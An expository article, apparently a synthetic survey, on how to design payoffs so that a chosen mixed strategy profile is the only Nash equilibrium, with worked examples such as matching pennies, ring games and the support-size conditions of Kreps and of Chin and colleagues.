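# Designing payoffs for many-agent games so that a stochastic joint policy is the only Nash equilibrium

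## Payoffs, mixed strategies and the aim of a single equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Game theorists usually take the rules and rewards as given and work out how rational participants would play. In one branch, a designer, such as a regulator, the maker of a board game or an attacker who tampers with rewards, starts from the desired behaviour and looks for rewards that will bring it about. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) describes this as the inverse of computing equilibria, and gives the example of institutions that consider the behaviour they expect when designing taxes or markets. In a particularly demanding version of this problem, the behaviour has to involve chance, and the rewards must leave the participants no other stable way to play.

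### Games, joint policies and Nash equilibrium

A one-shot game has n agents, often called players in the literature. Each agent has a finite list of actions, and all agents choose at the same time. A payoff table u_i gives agent i's reward for every joint action, meaning every combination of the agents' choices. The number of payoffs grows quickly with n. If each agent has two actions, three agents have eight joint actions and 24 payoffs in total, while ten agents have 1,024 joint actions and 10,240 payoffs.

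An agent may choose its action at random, in which case its strategy is a probability distribution over its actions. The actions with positive probability form the strategy's support. A strategy with one action in its support is pure, and any other is mixed. *An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2004) interprets this distribution in two equivalent ways. Either one individual randomises afresh on each occasion, or a population fills the agent's role and each probability is the share of that population choosing the action.

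A joint policy π = (π_1, …, π_n) lists one distribution per agent. It is stochastic if at least one agent mixes, and fully mixed if every agent gives every action positive probability. Since the agents draw independently, the probability of a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) is the product of the individual probabilities, and agent i's expected payoff is

u_i(π) = Σ_a π_1(a_1) × … × π_n(a_n) × u_i(a).

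A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if agents can use mixed strategies. Matching pennies has none without them. In this game, two agents, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

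| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell of this table is stable, because one player can always gain by switching. From heads–heads, Column gains by switching to tails, and Row then gains by switching to tails too. Column then switches back to heads and Row follows, which returns them to heads–heads. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that a learning algorithm restricted to deterministic strategies will repeat this cycle for as long as it trains.

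Let Row show heads with probability p and Column with probability q. Column's expected payoff is 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. If p were above 1/2 in equilibrium, Column would always show tails. Row's best reply would then be tails, making p = 0, a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if p is below 1/2, so p must be 1/2. Row will mix only if its two actions have the same expected payoff, which requires 2q − 1 = 1 − 2q, or q = 1/2. Matching pennies therefore has exactly one equilibrium, which is stochastic and gives each agent an expected payoff of 0.

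Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, which means the payoffs in every cell add to zero. A general-sum game has no such restriction. Correlated equilibrium is a looser notion than Nash equilibrium because the agents' draws need not be independent. A mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each agent its own part, and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying. Garrido-Merchán describes the difference in programming terms as one call to a random number generator instead of n, one for each agent.

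### Indifference, and why an agent's payoffs govern the other agents

The last step of the matching-pennies argument holds in every game. With the other agents' strategies held fixed, the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of what the actions in its support earn. An average can equal the highest available payoff only if everything that goes into it does. So in any equilibrium all the actions in an agent's support earn the same, and no action outside it earns more. If π_{−i} stands for the strategies of everyone except agent i, then

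u_i(a, π_{−i}) = u_i(a′, π_{−i}) for all actions a, a′ in agent i's support.

These are the indifference conditions. They do not include agent i's own probabilities, so agent i's payoffs determine how the other agents must mix, and agent i's own mix depends on the others' payoffs.

Suppose Row's reward for heads–heads in matching pennies rises from 1 to 3 and Column's payoffs stay the same. Row's indifference condition becomes 3q − (1 − q) = 1 − 2q, so Column's probability of heads, q, falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Column's condition is unchanged, so Row's probability of heads, p, stays at 1/2 even though its reward for matching on heads is higher. A designer who wants to shift Row's probabilities therefore has to change Column's payoffs. With more than two agents, each agent's payoffs constrain the probabilities of all the others jointly, which makes the calculation more complicated.

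An equilibrium is strict if every deviation leaves the deviating agent worse off. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property to install pure targets in two-agent zero-sum games. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because an agent that mixes can switch to any single action in its support without losing anything. A designer with a pure target can reward each agent more for complying than for anything else. This doesn't work with a stochastic target, because an agent has no reason to keep mixing if an extra reward makes one action in the support better than another. In matching pennies, the agents' reactions to each other rule out the alternatives. If Row starts to favour heads, Row loses nothing at first, but Column now has a reason to change its strategy.

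A lone agent can therefore never have a stochastic policy as its only optimum. Garrido-Merchán proves that in a game with one agent the equilibria are exactly the distributions whose support lies within the set of best actions. The only optimum is pure if a single action is best, and if two actions tie for best, every mixture of them is optimal too. Wu (2024), in the doctoral dissertation *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, shows the same for a degenerate two-agent game where the first agent has one action and the second has two. For (1/2, 1/2) to be optimal for the second agent, its two payoffs must be equal, but then every other pair of probabilities is also optimal, so no payoffs make (1/2, 1/2) the unique equilibrium. Methods for designing the rewards of a single reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards) therefore cannot help a designer who wants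 a mix to be the only solution.

### Why a stochastic target, and why only one equilibrium

*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for wanting agents to randomise. If actions stand for resources such as roads or advertising slots, a designer may want all of them used, and if they stand for customers or requests, the designer may want all of them served. In board games and video games, varied play is more entertaining. Some games also have equilibria with awkward probabilities that ordinary people would struggle to find or carry out, and a designer could replace these with an even mix over a few actions. An attacker who rewrites the payoffs may also prefer to leave a mixed equilibrium, because most games have mixed equilibria and one may therefore arouse less suspicion than a pure equilibrium.

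The case for uniqueness is about prediction. Two people want to spend an evening together; Row prefers the opera and Column the football.

| | Column: opera | Column: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This game, known as the battle of the sexes, has a mixed equilibrium in which Row chooses the opera with probability 2/3 and Column with probability 1/3. Suppose a designer had picked these payoffs to get that mix. The mix satisfies every indifference condition, but both agents going to the opera is also an equilibrium, and so is both going to the football. Under the mix, the agents choose different events with probability 5/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. Either pure equilibrium pays both of them more. The designer would have made the target one of three equilibria and would still have little idea what the agents would do.

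Han and colleagues raise the same problem for a new administrator who inherits a system with many equilibria. Rational agents will look for one of them, but the administrator cannot tell which. A unique equilibrium removes this doubt because, as Wu and colleagues put it, agents will find the target whatever solver they use. This argument assumes that the agents compute an equilibrium, so it leaves open whether agents that adapt by trial and error settle on a mixed one.

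### The design problem

Wu and colleagues state the problem for two agents in a zero-sum game and call it game modification. Written for n agents, it starts from the original payoffs u°, a target π, a bound b on the size of any payoff, and a cost function ℓ that measures how far the new payoffs depart from the old. The designer looks for payoffs u that

minimise ℓ(u, u°), subject to

- π is a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs u;
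- that game has no other Nash equilibrium;
- −b ≤ u_i(a) ≤ b for every agent i and every joint action a.

The original formulation also lets the designer require the value of the game to lie in a chosen range. The value is the first agent's expected payoff at equilibrium, which is the same for every equilibrium of a two-agent zero-sum game. One of the paper's examples is a simplified version of the hand game two-finger Morra, with payoffs 2, −3, −3 and 4 to the first agent. In the only equilibrium, each agent plays its first action with probability 7/12, and the first agent loses 1/12 per round on average. Changing the payoffs to 2.04, −2.86, −2.86 and 4 keeps the same mix as the only equilibrium and makes the game fair, up to rounding.

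Wu and colleagues measure the cost of changing the payoffs in two ways, depending on how the designer pays. A one-time cost adds up the absolute changes to all entries, as if the designer had to amend a published table. A "forever" cost weights each change by the probability that agents playing the target land on that cell, which suits a designer who must make up the difference in every round.

The one-time cost and the forever cost differ in Wu and colleagues' example of two water companies that share a spring. Each company can pollute or not. The first has a filter that copes with one polluter but not with two, and the second has no filter, so the first has an advantage of 1 if exactly one of them pollutes and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each company pollutes half the time. A government that wants neither to pollute can make that the only equilibrium by changing the first company's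 payoff for polluting alone from 1 to just below 0. The one-time cost is then a little over 1. It can be as close to 1 as the designer likes but has no minimum, because at a payoff of exactly 0 the first company polluting alone becomes a second equilibrium. Their program keeps a margin of 0.01 and returns a cost of 1.01. The forever cost is zero, since the altered cell never comes up in play. If the target is fully mixed, every cell comes up sooner or later, so every change adds to the forever cost.

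The constraints differ greatly in difficulty. Once the designer has fixed the target, its probabilities are known numbers, so the indifference conditions are linear equations in the unknown payoffs. The requirement that actions outside the support earn no more is a set of linear inequalities, and so is the bound. This holds for any number of agents. Uniqueness is much harder to impose because it requires ruling out infinitely many other joint policies. For two-agent zero-sum games, Wu and colleagues replaced this requirement with an exact algebraic test, but they left general-sum games with many agents to future work. Han and colleagues pose the problem for n agents but solve it only for pure targets.

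Three tasks hide inside the formal statement, and progress on one need not carry over to the others.

- **Construction** means finding any game at all with the target as its only equilibrium, with no regard to the original payoffs. For two agents who should each mix evenly over two actions, matching pennies will do.
- **Verification** starts from a given game and a given target and settles whether a further equilibrium exists. The battle of the sexes fails here.
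- **Optimisation** means searching through all the games that would pass verification for the least costly. Wu and colleagues single this out as the hardest, and it needs a condition for uniqueness that is both necessary and sufficient. With a merely sufficient condition the designer would get a valid game, but might overlook a cheaper one that the condition happens to exclude.

The same problem arises in games that last several steps. In a Markov game, the joint action determines both the agents' immediate rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Each state at each step can be treated as a one-step game whose payoffs combine the immediate rewards with those the agents expect to earn afterwards. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a joint policy that forms a Nash equilibrium in every one of these games. Wu and colleagues note that making this equilibrium unique in a two-agent zero-sum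 Markov game requires a unique Nash equilibrium in each one-step game.

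## Which stochastic targets can be the only equilibrium: results for two agents and for many, 1950 to 1981

Some stochastic targets cannot be the only equilibrium, whatever payoffs the designer chooses. Whether a target can be depends on how many actions each agent uses, not on the exact probabilities. For two agents, the literature starts with Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, who studied the solution sets of zero-sum games in 1950. Millham (1972), in *Constructing bimatrix games with special properties*, presented techniques for building bimatrix games (two-agent games with a separate payoff table for each agent) around equilibria chosen in advance. V. L. Kreps in 1974 and Heuer in *Uniqueness of equilibrium points in bimatrix games* (1979) then studied uniqueness.

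### Two agents need supports of equal size

Suppose Row mixes over m_1 actions and Column over m_2, with m_1 > m_2. Row's probabilities add to 1, so m_1 − 1 of them are free. Only Column's m_2 − 1 linear indifference conditions restrict them. Because there are more free probabilities than equations, the solutions include at least a line through the target. If Row's mix moves a short way along that line, Row's probabilities stay positive, Column stays indifferent, and Row's incentives don't change because Column's mix hasn't changed. Every point on that stretch of the line is therefore an equilibrium.

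For example, let Row's target be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and Column's (1/2, 1/2). Say that Column gains 1 by choosing its first action over its second if Row plays action 1 or action 2, and loses 2 by doing so if Row plays action 3. Column is indifferent when

p_1 + p_2 − 2p_3 = 0,

which fixes p_3 at 1/3 but leaves p_1 and p_2 free to trade against each other. Row can play (1/3 + s, 1/3 − s, 1/3) for any s between −1/3 and 1/3. Other payoffs for Column would tilt the line, but they couldn't get rid of it, because one equation cannot fix two free numbers.

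The argument has a gap if Column has actions outside its support. Such an action may earn as much as the ones Column uses, and then any small shift in Row's mix could make it better. Suppose Row mixes evenly over two actions while Column plays only A. Column prefers B if Row plays its first action more often, and C if Row plays its second more often. Only the even mix keeps Column at A, so there is no line of equilibria. But there is always another equilibrium. If Row prefers its first action against both B and C, then Row's first action and B form an equilibrium. If Row prefers its second action against both, its second action and C do. If Row prefers different actions against B and C, Row's even mix forms an equilibrium with a mix of B and C that leaves Row indifferent.

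An equilibrium is quasi-strict if every unused action earns strictly less than the used ones. Every two-agent game has at least one quasi-strict equilibrium, so a unique equilibrium must be quasi-strict. This completes the argument that an equilibrium in which the two agents' supports differ in size is never unique.

Supports of unequal size also arise only by coincidence. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (2020) shows that in randomly perturbed two-agent games, with probability 1, both agents use the same number of actions in every equilibrium, and each pair of supports has at most one equilibrium. A game can still have equilibria on several pairs of supports, as the battle of the sexes does, so equal support sizes do not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

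Equal size is still enough for *some* suitable game to exist, such as a weighted version of matching pennies. Let Row's target be x = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and Column's be y = (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). If both choose action k, Row receives 1/y_k and Column loses 1/x_k. If they choose different actions, both receive 0.

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 6, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
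| **Row: 2** | 0, 0 | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −6 |

If Column plays some mix q, Row's action k earns q_k/y_k. If q differs from y, these ratios are not all equal, so Row leaves at least one action unused. Column then plays only actions that Row never plays, because this avoids all losses. Every action Row plays therefore earns zero, but Row could earn a positive amount by switching to an action Column uses, which is a contradiction. So q = y. Column therefore uses all three actions, which it will do only if they all give it the same expected loss, so Row must play x.

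The construction works for any number of actions. The designer gives each action outside the target's support a payoff below anything the agent could otherwise get, so no agent plays it in equilibrium. Adding a constant to all of one agent's payoffs changes that agent's expected payoff without affecting any incentive. *Constructing bimatrix games with unique equilibrium points* (1988) describes a wide class of two-agent games in which the designer can also choose both the unique equilibrium and the agents' expected payoffs in advance.

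### Why the probabilities drop out

The same rescaling works for any number of agents. Suppose a game with payoffs u has σ as its only equilibrium, and the designer wants τ, which has the same supports but other probabilities. Define new payoffs

u′_i(a) = u_i(a) × Π_{j≠i} σ_j(a_j)/τ_j(a_j),

with the ratio set to 1 for any action outside the support. Take any strategies x′ for the other agents in the new game. Agent i's expected payoffs against x′ are proportional to its expected payoffs in the old game against strategies x, where x_j(a_j) is x′_j(a_j) times the same ratio, scaled so that the probabilities add to 1. All of agent i's actions share the same factor of proportionality, so its best replies are the same in both games.

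Each equilibrium of the new game therefore matches exactly one of the old game, with the same supports, and τ matches σ. If a designer can isolate one target with given supports, the designer can isolate all of them. (The weighted table above is what this recipe gives, up to a constant factor, from a three-action matching game in which both agents mix evenly.)

### More agents: counting equations

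With n agents, hold everyone except agent i at the target and let only agent i's mix vary. For a fully mixed target, m_i is simply agent i's number of actions, and m_i − 1 of its probabilities are free. Each other agent j contributes m_j − 1 indifference conditions, and these are linear in agent i's probabilities, since the remaining strategies are fixed. If the free numbers outnumber the equations, a line of equilibria runs through the target just as it did for two agents. A fully mixed target can be unique only if

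m_i − 1 ≤ Σ_{j≠i} (m_j − 1) for every agent i.

For two agents, the condition is m_1 ≤ m_2 and m_2 ≤ m_1, so the supports must be the same size. With three agents, the sizes can differ. For example, 3, 2 and 2 actions satisfy the condition because 2 ≤ 1 + 1, but 4, 2 and 2 do not because 3 > 1 + 1.

Chin, Parthasarathy and Raghavan, in *Structure of Equilibria in N-person Non-cooperative Games* (1974), reached this inequality while studying completely mixed games, in which *every* equilibrium is fully mixed. They proved it for three agents in another form, that the total number of actions must exceed twice the number available to the agent with the most. They report that Kaplansky showed in 1945 that a zero-sum game of this kind has a square payoff table and one optimal strategy for each agent, and that Raghavan extended the result to bimatrix games in 1970.

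In their proof, they suppose that agent 1 has too many actions. Some change in its mix then shifts the payoffs of all agent 2's actions by one common amount, and likewise for agent 3. Agent 1 can keep changing its mix in that direction until one of its probabilities reaches zero, and the result is still an equilibrium but no longer fully mixed.

Abo, Portakal and Sodomaco (2025), in *A Vector Bundle Approach to Nash Equilibria*, derive the same inequality using algebraic geometry. A generic game, meaning one outside an exceptional set of payoffs of measure zero, has no fully mixed equilibrium if one agent's m_i − 1 exceeds the sum of the others'. With 4, 2 and 2 actions, the payoffs must satisfy one extra equation for a fully mixed equilibrium to exist, because agent 1's indifference imposes three conditions on only two free probabilities, one each for agents 2 and 3. A designer can choose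 payoffs that make the three conditions consistent, but the target then lies on a line of other equilibria.

This shortage of free numbers arises because the agents choose independently. Two agents with two actions each have three free numbers between them if they can correlate their choices, but only two if they cannot. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) works out the same case of 4, 2 and 2 actions and finds that the equilibrium equations of a generic game, which have no solution under full independence, have solutions once two agents can correlate their choices.

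An example at the very edge of the inequality shows that three agents do not need equal supports. Let agent 1 play its three actions with probabilities p_1, p_2 and p_3, and let q and r be the probabilities with which agents 2 and 3 play their first actions. Choose the payoffs so that:

- agent 1's three actions earn q − 1/2, r − 1/2 and 1 − q − r;
- agent 2 gains 1/3 − p_1 by playing its first action instead of its second;
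- agent 3 gains 1/3 − p_2 by playing its first action instead of its second.

Agent 1's three payoffs always add to zero. Suppose that in some equilibrium they are not all zero, so the highest is positive. If p_1 were above 1/3, agent 2 would set q = 0 and action 1 would yield −1/2, so agent 1 would not play it. Hence p_1 is at most 1/3, and by the same reasoning so is p_2. Then p_3 is at least 1/3, so action 3 is among the best and yields a positive payoff. But if p_1 were below 1/3, agent 2 would set q = 1 and action 3 would yield −r, which is not positive. So p_1 = 1/3, and likewise p_2 = 1/3. Agent 1 therefore plays all three actions, so their payoffs are equal and, since they add to zero, all zero, which contradicts the assumption. The payoffs are therefore all zero in every equilibrium, which gives q = r = 1/2. Agents 2 and 3 mix like this only if p_1 and p_2 are both 1/3, so the only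 equilibrium has agent 1 playing (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Rescaling turns this game into one for any fully mixed target with 3, 2 and 2 actions.

V. L. Kreps gave the general answer in 1981, in the *International Journal of Game Theory*. According to Abo and colleagues, Kreps used the inequality in a necessary and sufficient condition for the existence of a game with a unique fully mixed equilibrium. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, say the 1981 paper characterises which mixed joint policies can be the unique equilibrium of some game. They highlight one consequence, that every fully mixed target qualifies when each agent has two actions.

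If a target leaves some actions unused, it is easy to show that satisfying the inequality on its supports is sufficient. The designer builds a game on the supports alone, then adds the unused actions with payoffs so low that nobody plays them. Showing that the inequality is necessary is harder, because an unused action may tie with the used ones and cut the line of equilibria down to a point. For two agents, the existence of a quasi-strict equilibrium rules this out. With more agents, counting equations alone does not prove that a target with unused actions must satisfy the inequality.

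### When every equilibrium is fully mixed

The inequality only rules out a line of equilibria through the target. A game can satisfy it and still have equilibria elsewhere. Chin and colleagues give a three-agent game, with 3, 2 and 2 actions, in which agent 1's even mix is the only strategy that forms an equilibrium with the other agents' even mixes. This rules out the line, but the game also has a pure equilibrium.

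In a two-agent completely mixed game, ruling out equilibria with unused actions is enough, because only one fully mixed equilibrium can remain. Chin and colleagues asked whether this carries over to three agents. Their answer was no, and their reason shows what changes when a third agent joins. Agent 1's indifference conditions now contain products of the other agents' probabilities. In their example, again with 3, 2 and 2 actions, the conditions are

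6qr − 4.5q − 0.5r + 1 = 0 and 6qr − 5q + 1 = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives q = r, and substituting back gives 6q² − 5q + 1 = 0, so q is 1/2 or 1/3. The game therefore has two fully mixed equilibria. Agent 1 plays (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in both, while agents 2 and 3 each play their first action with probability 1/2 in one and 1/3 in the other.

Chin and colleagues also said, mistakenly, that these two were the game's only equilibria, which would make it a completely mixed game without a unique equilibrium. With the payoffs they printed, there is another equilibrium in which agent 1 plays (4/5, 0, 1/5) and agents 2 and 3 play their first actions with probabilities 171/716 and 5/44.

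A year earlier, Harsanyi had proved in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* (1973) that almost all finite games have a finite and odd number of equilibria. Both fully mixed equilibria in the example survive small changes in the payoffs. If there were no others, every game close enough to this one would also have exactly two, contradicting the theorem, so the example must have another equilibrium. The broader claim could still be right for larger games, which might have three fully mixed equilibria and no others, but it needs a different example.

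Chin and colleagues found conditions that restore uniqueness. A completely mixed game has only one equilibrium if its set of equilibria is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If there were two equilibria, extending the straight line through them would eventually lead to an equilibrium in which some agent gives an action zero probability, so the game would not be completely mixed.

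The more useful exception concerns three agents with two actions each, for which a completely mixed game always has exactly one equilibrium. The proof required checking many cases. The equilibria of such a game depend only on twelve numbers, which give each agent's advantage from its first action for each of the four combinations of the other agents' actions. If none of the numbers is zero, their signs can form 2¹² = 4,096 patterns. A computer eliminated most of these, and Chin and colleagues checked the remaining 762 and published a few typical ones.

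For almost all games, a step of their proof can be combined with Harsanyi's theorem to give a much shorter argument. Eliminating p and q from the three indifference conditions leaves an equation in r of degree at most two, and each value of r belongs to at most one equilibrium, so there are at most two fully mixed equilibria. By Harsanyi's theorem, almost all games have an odd number of equilibria, so if all of a game's equilibria are fully mixed, there is exactly one.

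With three agents and two actions each, a designer therefore only has to show that no equilibrium has an agent playing a pure strategy. This means checking six cases, one for each agent fixed at each of its two actions. Orzech and Rinard check these cases to prove that a game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 has a unique equilibrium, in which all the probabilities are irrational. Chin and colleagues left open whether the result holds for more than three agents with two actions each.

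### A ring of agents

For agents with two actions there is also a simple construction that needs no case check and works for any n. Arrange the agents in a ring, so that each one's payoff depends only on its own action and the next agent's. Write x_i for the probability with which agent i plays its first action, and t_i for the target value of x_i, strictly between 0 and 1. Choose the payoffs so that agent i's advantage from its first action is

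g_i (x_{i+1} − t_{i+1}),

where the slope g_i is any nonzero number and the last agent is followed by the first. At the target every advantage is zero, so everyone is indifferent and the target is an equilibrium whatever the slopes are. Whether it is the only one depends on their signs.

In one example, three agents have targets (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) and slopes (1, 1, −1). The advantages are x_2 − 0.6 for agent 1, x_3 − 0.8 for agent 2 and 0.3 − x_1 for agent 3. If the second action always gives a payoff of 0, the following payoffs produce these advantages.

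| | First action, if the next agent plays its first | First action, if the next agent plays its second | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** (next: agent 2) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** (next: agent 3) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| **Agent 3** (next: agent 1) | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose an equilibrium had x_2 above 0.6. Agent 1 would then strictly prefer its first action, so x_1 = 1. Agent 3 would lose 0.7 by playing its first action, so x_3 = 0. Agent 2 would then lose 0.8 by playing its first action, so x_2 = 0, which contradicts the assumption. Now suppose x_2 were below 0.6. Then x_1 = 0, and agent 3 would gain 0.3 by playing its first action, so x_3 = 1. Agent 2 would then gain 0.2 by playing its first action, so x_2 = 1, which is also a contradiction. So x_2 must be 0.6. Agent 2 is then mixing, which requires x_3 = 0.8. Agent 3 is therefore mixing too, which requires x_1 = 0.3,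 so the target is the only equilibrium.

If agent 3's slope is changed from −1 to +1, its first action gives a payoff of 0.7 when agent 1 plays its first action and −0.3 otherwise. All the indifference conditions still hold at (0.3, 0.6, 0.8). But when all three agents play their first actions, switching alone would lower their payoffs by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7 respectively. When all three play their second actions, switching alone would lower their payoffs by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. The target is now one of three equilibria, and the other two are strict.

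The general rule follows from the same reasoning. If x_{i+1} is off its target, agent i has a strict preference and goes to 0 or 1, so x_i is off its target too. It is off on the same side as x_{i+1} if g_i is positive and on the opposite side if g_i is negative. The number of reversals around the ring must be even, because otherwise x_1 would be both above and below its target. So if an odd number of slopes are negative, the target is the only equilibrium. If the number is even, starting from x_1 = 0 and x_1 = 1 gives one pure equilibrium each, in addition to the target. A ring game therefore has a unique equilibrium exactly when the product of its slopes is negative, and otherwise it has exactly three.

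For two agents, the sign of the product of the slopes distinguishes two familiar games. Let p and q be the probabilities that Row and Column choose heads in matching pennies, or the opera in the battle of the sexes. In matching pennies, Row's advantage from heads is 4(q − 1/2) and Column's is −4(p − 1/2), so the product of the slopes is −16, and the mixed equilibrium is the only one. In the battle of the sexes, the advantages from the opera are 3(q − 1/3) for Row and 3(p − 2/3) for Column, so the product is 9, and there are three equilibria. With three agents responding to one another in a cycle, the mixed equilibrium is the only one if one or all three of them want to mismatch the agent they respond to and any others want to match, but not if exactly two want to mismatch.

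The ring game directly proves the result Orzech and Rinard take from Kreps, that every fully mixed target with two actions per agent is the unique equilibrium of some game. It also supports their remark that the target's probabilities appear in the payoffs of the game built for it, since 0.4 and −0.6 in the table are 1 − t_2 and −t_2. The construction still works if the size of payoffs is capped, because the designer can shrink the slopes as much as necessary without changing their signs.

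Larger designs can combine such pieces. For example, four agents with supports of 3, 3, 2 and 2 can play two separate two-agent games side by side. Orzech and Rinard build their games for six or more agents this way. When the agents can't be divided up like this, they attach two extra agents who force each other to copy the mix of an agent in one of the smaller games.

### From existence to the cheapest game

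A designer can sometimes eliminate unwanted equilibria by adding new actions while keeping the existing payoffs. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) shows that, if the new actions are all inferior replies to the equilibrium the designer wants to keep, they can make an isolated equilibrium unique exactly when its index is +1. The index is a whole number assigned to each isolated equilibrium so that the indices of a game with finitely many equilibria add up to +1. In the battle of the sexes, both pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has −1, so such actions could make either pure equilibrium unique but never the mixed one. The target in the ring game with three positive slopes also has index −1, because it shares the game with two strict equilibria of index +1, so the designer must change the payoffs of the existing actions.

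The restrictions on supports disappear if agents choose from infinitely many actions. Rehbeck (2018), in *Note on unique Nash equilibrium in continuous games*, shows that any mixed strategies with finite supports can then be the unique equilibrium of some game, and *A note on polynomial and separable games* has a similar result for two agents. A small example shows how the supports can differ in size. Agent 1 chooses between two actions, the first with probability p, and agent 2 chooses a number y between −1 and 1. Agent 1 receives −y from its first action and y from its second. Agent 2 receives 2y − y² if agent 1 plays its first action and −2y − y² otherwise, so its best choice is y = 2p − 1. If p is above 1/2, y is positive and agent 1 prefers its second action. If p is below 1/2, y is negative and agent 1 prefers its first. In the only equilibrium, agent 1 therefore mixes evenly and agent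 2 chooses y = 0, so the supports have sizes 2 and 1. Agent 2's unused actions just above and below zero rule out other equilibria, which in a finite game would require a second action in its support.

A construction that proves existence may be an expensive way to repair a given game. Suppose the original is the ring game with slopes (1, 1, 1) and the target is still (0.3, 0.6, 0.8). The sign rule suggests reversing one slope. Agent 2's first action gives it a payoff of 0.2 in two of the eight joint actions and −0.8 in two others. To reverse agent 2's slope, the designer has to move all four payoffs slightly past zero, at a one-time cost of a little over 2. Reversing the slope of agent 1 or agent 3 instead has the same cost.

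There is a cheaper game outside the ring family. Leave agents 1 and 3 alone, and let agent 2's first action pay as follows.

| | Agent 1 plays its first action | Agent 1 plays its second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 3 plays its first action** | −0.01 (was 0.2) | −0.01 (was 0.2) |
| **Agent 3 plays its second action** | −0.8 (unchanged) | 0.4 (was −0.8) |

The changes add up to 1.62. If x_1 is above 0.3, agent 3 plays its first action. Agent 2 would then lose 0.01 by playing its first action, so it plays its second, and agent 1 responds with its second, which contradicts the assumption. If x_1 is below 0.3, agent 3 plays its second action, agent 2's first action earns 0.4 − 1.2x_1, which is positive, and agent 1 responds with its first action, which is also a contradiction. So x_1 = 0.3, which requires x_2 = 0.6, and agent 2's indifference then gives x_3 = 0.8. The target is again the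 only equilibrium, with changes that total about four-fifths as much as before. Shrinking the margin of 0.01 would bring the total down towards 1.54, and spreading the changes over several agents might reduce it further. Neither the inequality on supports nor the sign rule gives a lower limit on this total.

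## Why other equilibria are hard to rule out with three or more agents, 1973 to 2025

To find the cheapest game, a designer has to search all the payoffs that make the target the only equilibrium. With three or more agents, this set is hard to describe. The indifference conditions at the target are linear in the payoffs, but the conditions for other equilibria are polynomial in the action probabilities and can have many solutions.

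### Linear in the payoffs, polynomial in the probabilities

Take three agents with two actions each, and let x_i again be the probability of agent i's first action. Agent 1's advantage from its first action is

f_1 = A x_2 x_3 + B x_2 + C x_3 + D,

where A, B, C and D are sums and differences of agent 1's payoffs. If a designer puts in the target's values for x_2 and x_3, the indifference condition f_1 = 0 becomes a single linear equation in agent 1's eight payoffs. Agents 2 and 3 also have one equation each. The 24 payoffs therefore have to satisfy only three linear equations, so it is easy to make the target *an* equilibrium.

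Listing all the equilibria of a given game is the reverse task. A, B, C and D are now numbers, and the equation contains the product of the unknowns x_2 and x_3. Orzech and Rinard note that with n agents, the degree of these polynomials can reach n − 1. With two agents it is 1, so linear algebra settles many questions about two-agent games. *Universality of Nash Equilibria* (Datta, 2003) relies on a lemma that payoffs can be chosen to give the indifference equations any coefficients. A designer therefore cannot count on the equations having any helpful structure, except that no product contains two probabilities of the same agent.

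Call any joint policy other than the target a rival. At a rival σ, agent i's gain from switching to action a is

u_i(a, σ_{−i}) − u_i(σ),

which is linear in the payoffs for any given σ. But to rule σ out, the designer needs only one such gain to be positive. It can belong to agent 1, *or* to agent 2, *or* to agent 3. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear constraints, needs a list of constraints that must all hold and cannot handle a choice between them.

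The ring game with targets (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) and slopes (1, 1, −1) shows how the choice varies from one rival to the next. The table lists the game's eight pure joint policies.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | first | agent 3 |
| first | first | second | agent 2 |
| first | second | first | all three |
| first | second | second | agent 1 |
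| second | first | first | agent 1 |
| second | first | second | all three |
| second | second | first | agent 2 |
| second | second | second | agent 3 |

In six of the eight rows only one agent gains, and that agent varies from row to row. A designer could make the constraints linear by choosing in advance which agent should gain at each pure rival. But there are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to assign one agent to each row, and infinitely many mixed rivals would still have to be ruled out.

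The "or" also means that averaging the payoffs of two games that each have the target as their only equilibrium can produce a game with several. Ring games with slopes (3, −1, 1) and (−1, 3, 1) both have the target as their only equilibrium, since the product of the slopes is negative. Averaging their payoffs gives slopes of (1, 1, 1), and that game has three equilibria. The same problem occurs with two agents when the games being averaged have slopes (3, −1) and (−1, 3).

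The designer can sort the infinitely many rival joint policies into a finite list of cases, one for each combination of supports, but a third agent makes some cases harder to check. With two agents, the equilibrium conditions for given supports are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can settle each case. With three agents, the case in which everyone mixes involves quadratic equations. The number of cases also grows quickly. Three agents with two actions each have 27 combinations of supports, while ten such agents have 59,049, with equations of degree up to 9.

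### How many equilibria can share a game

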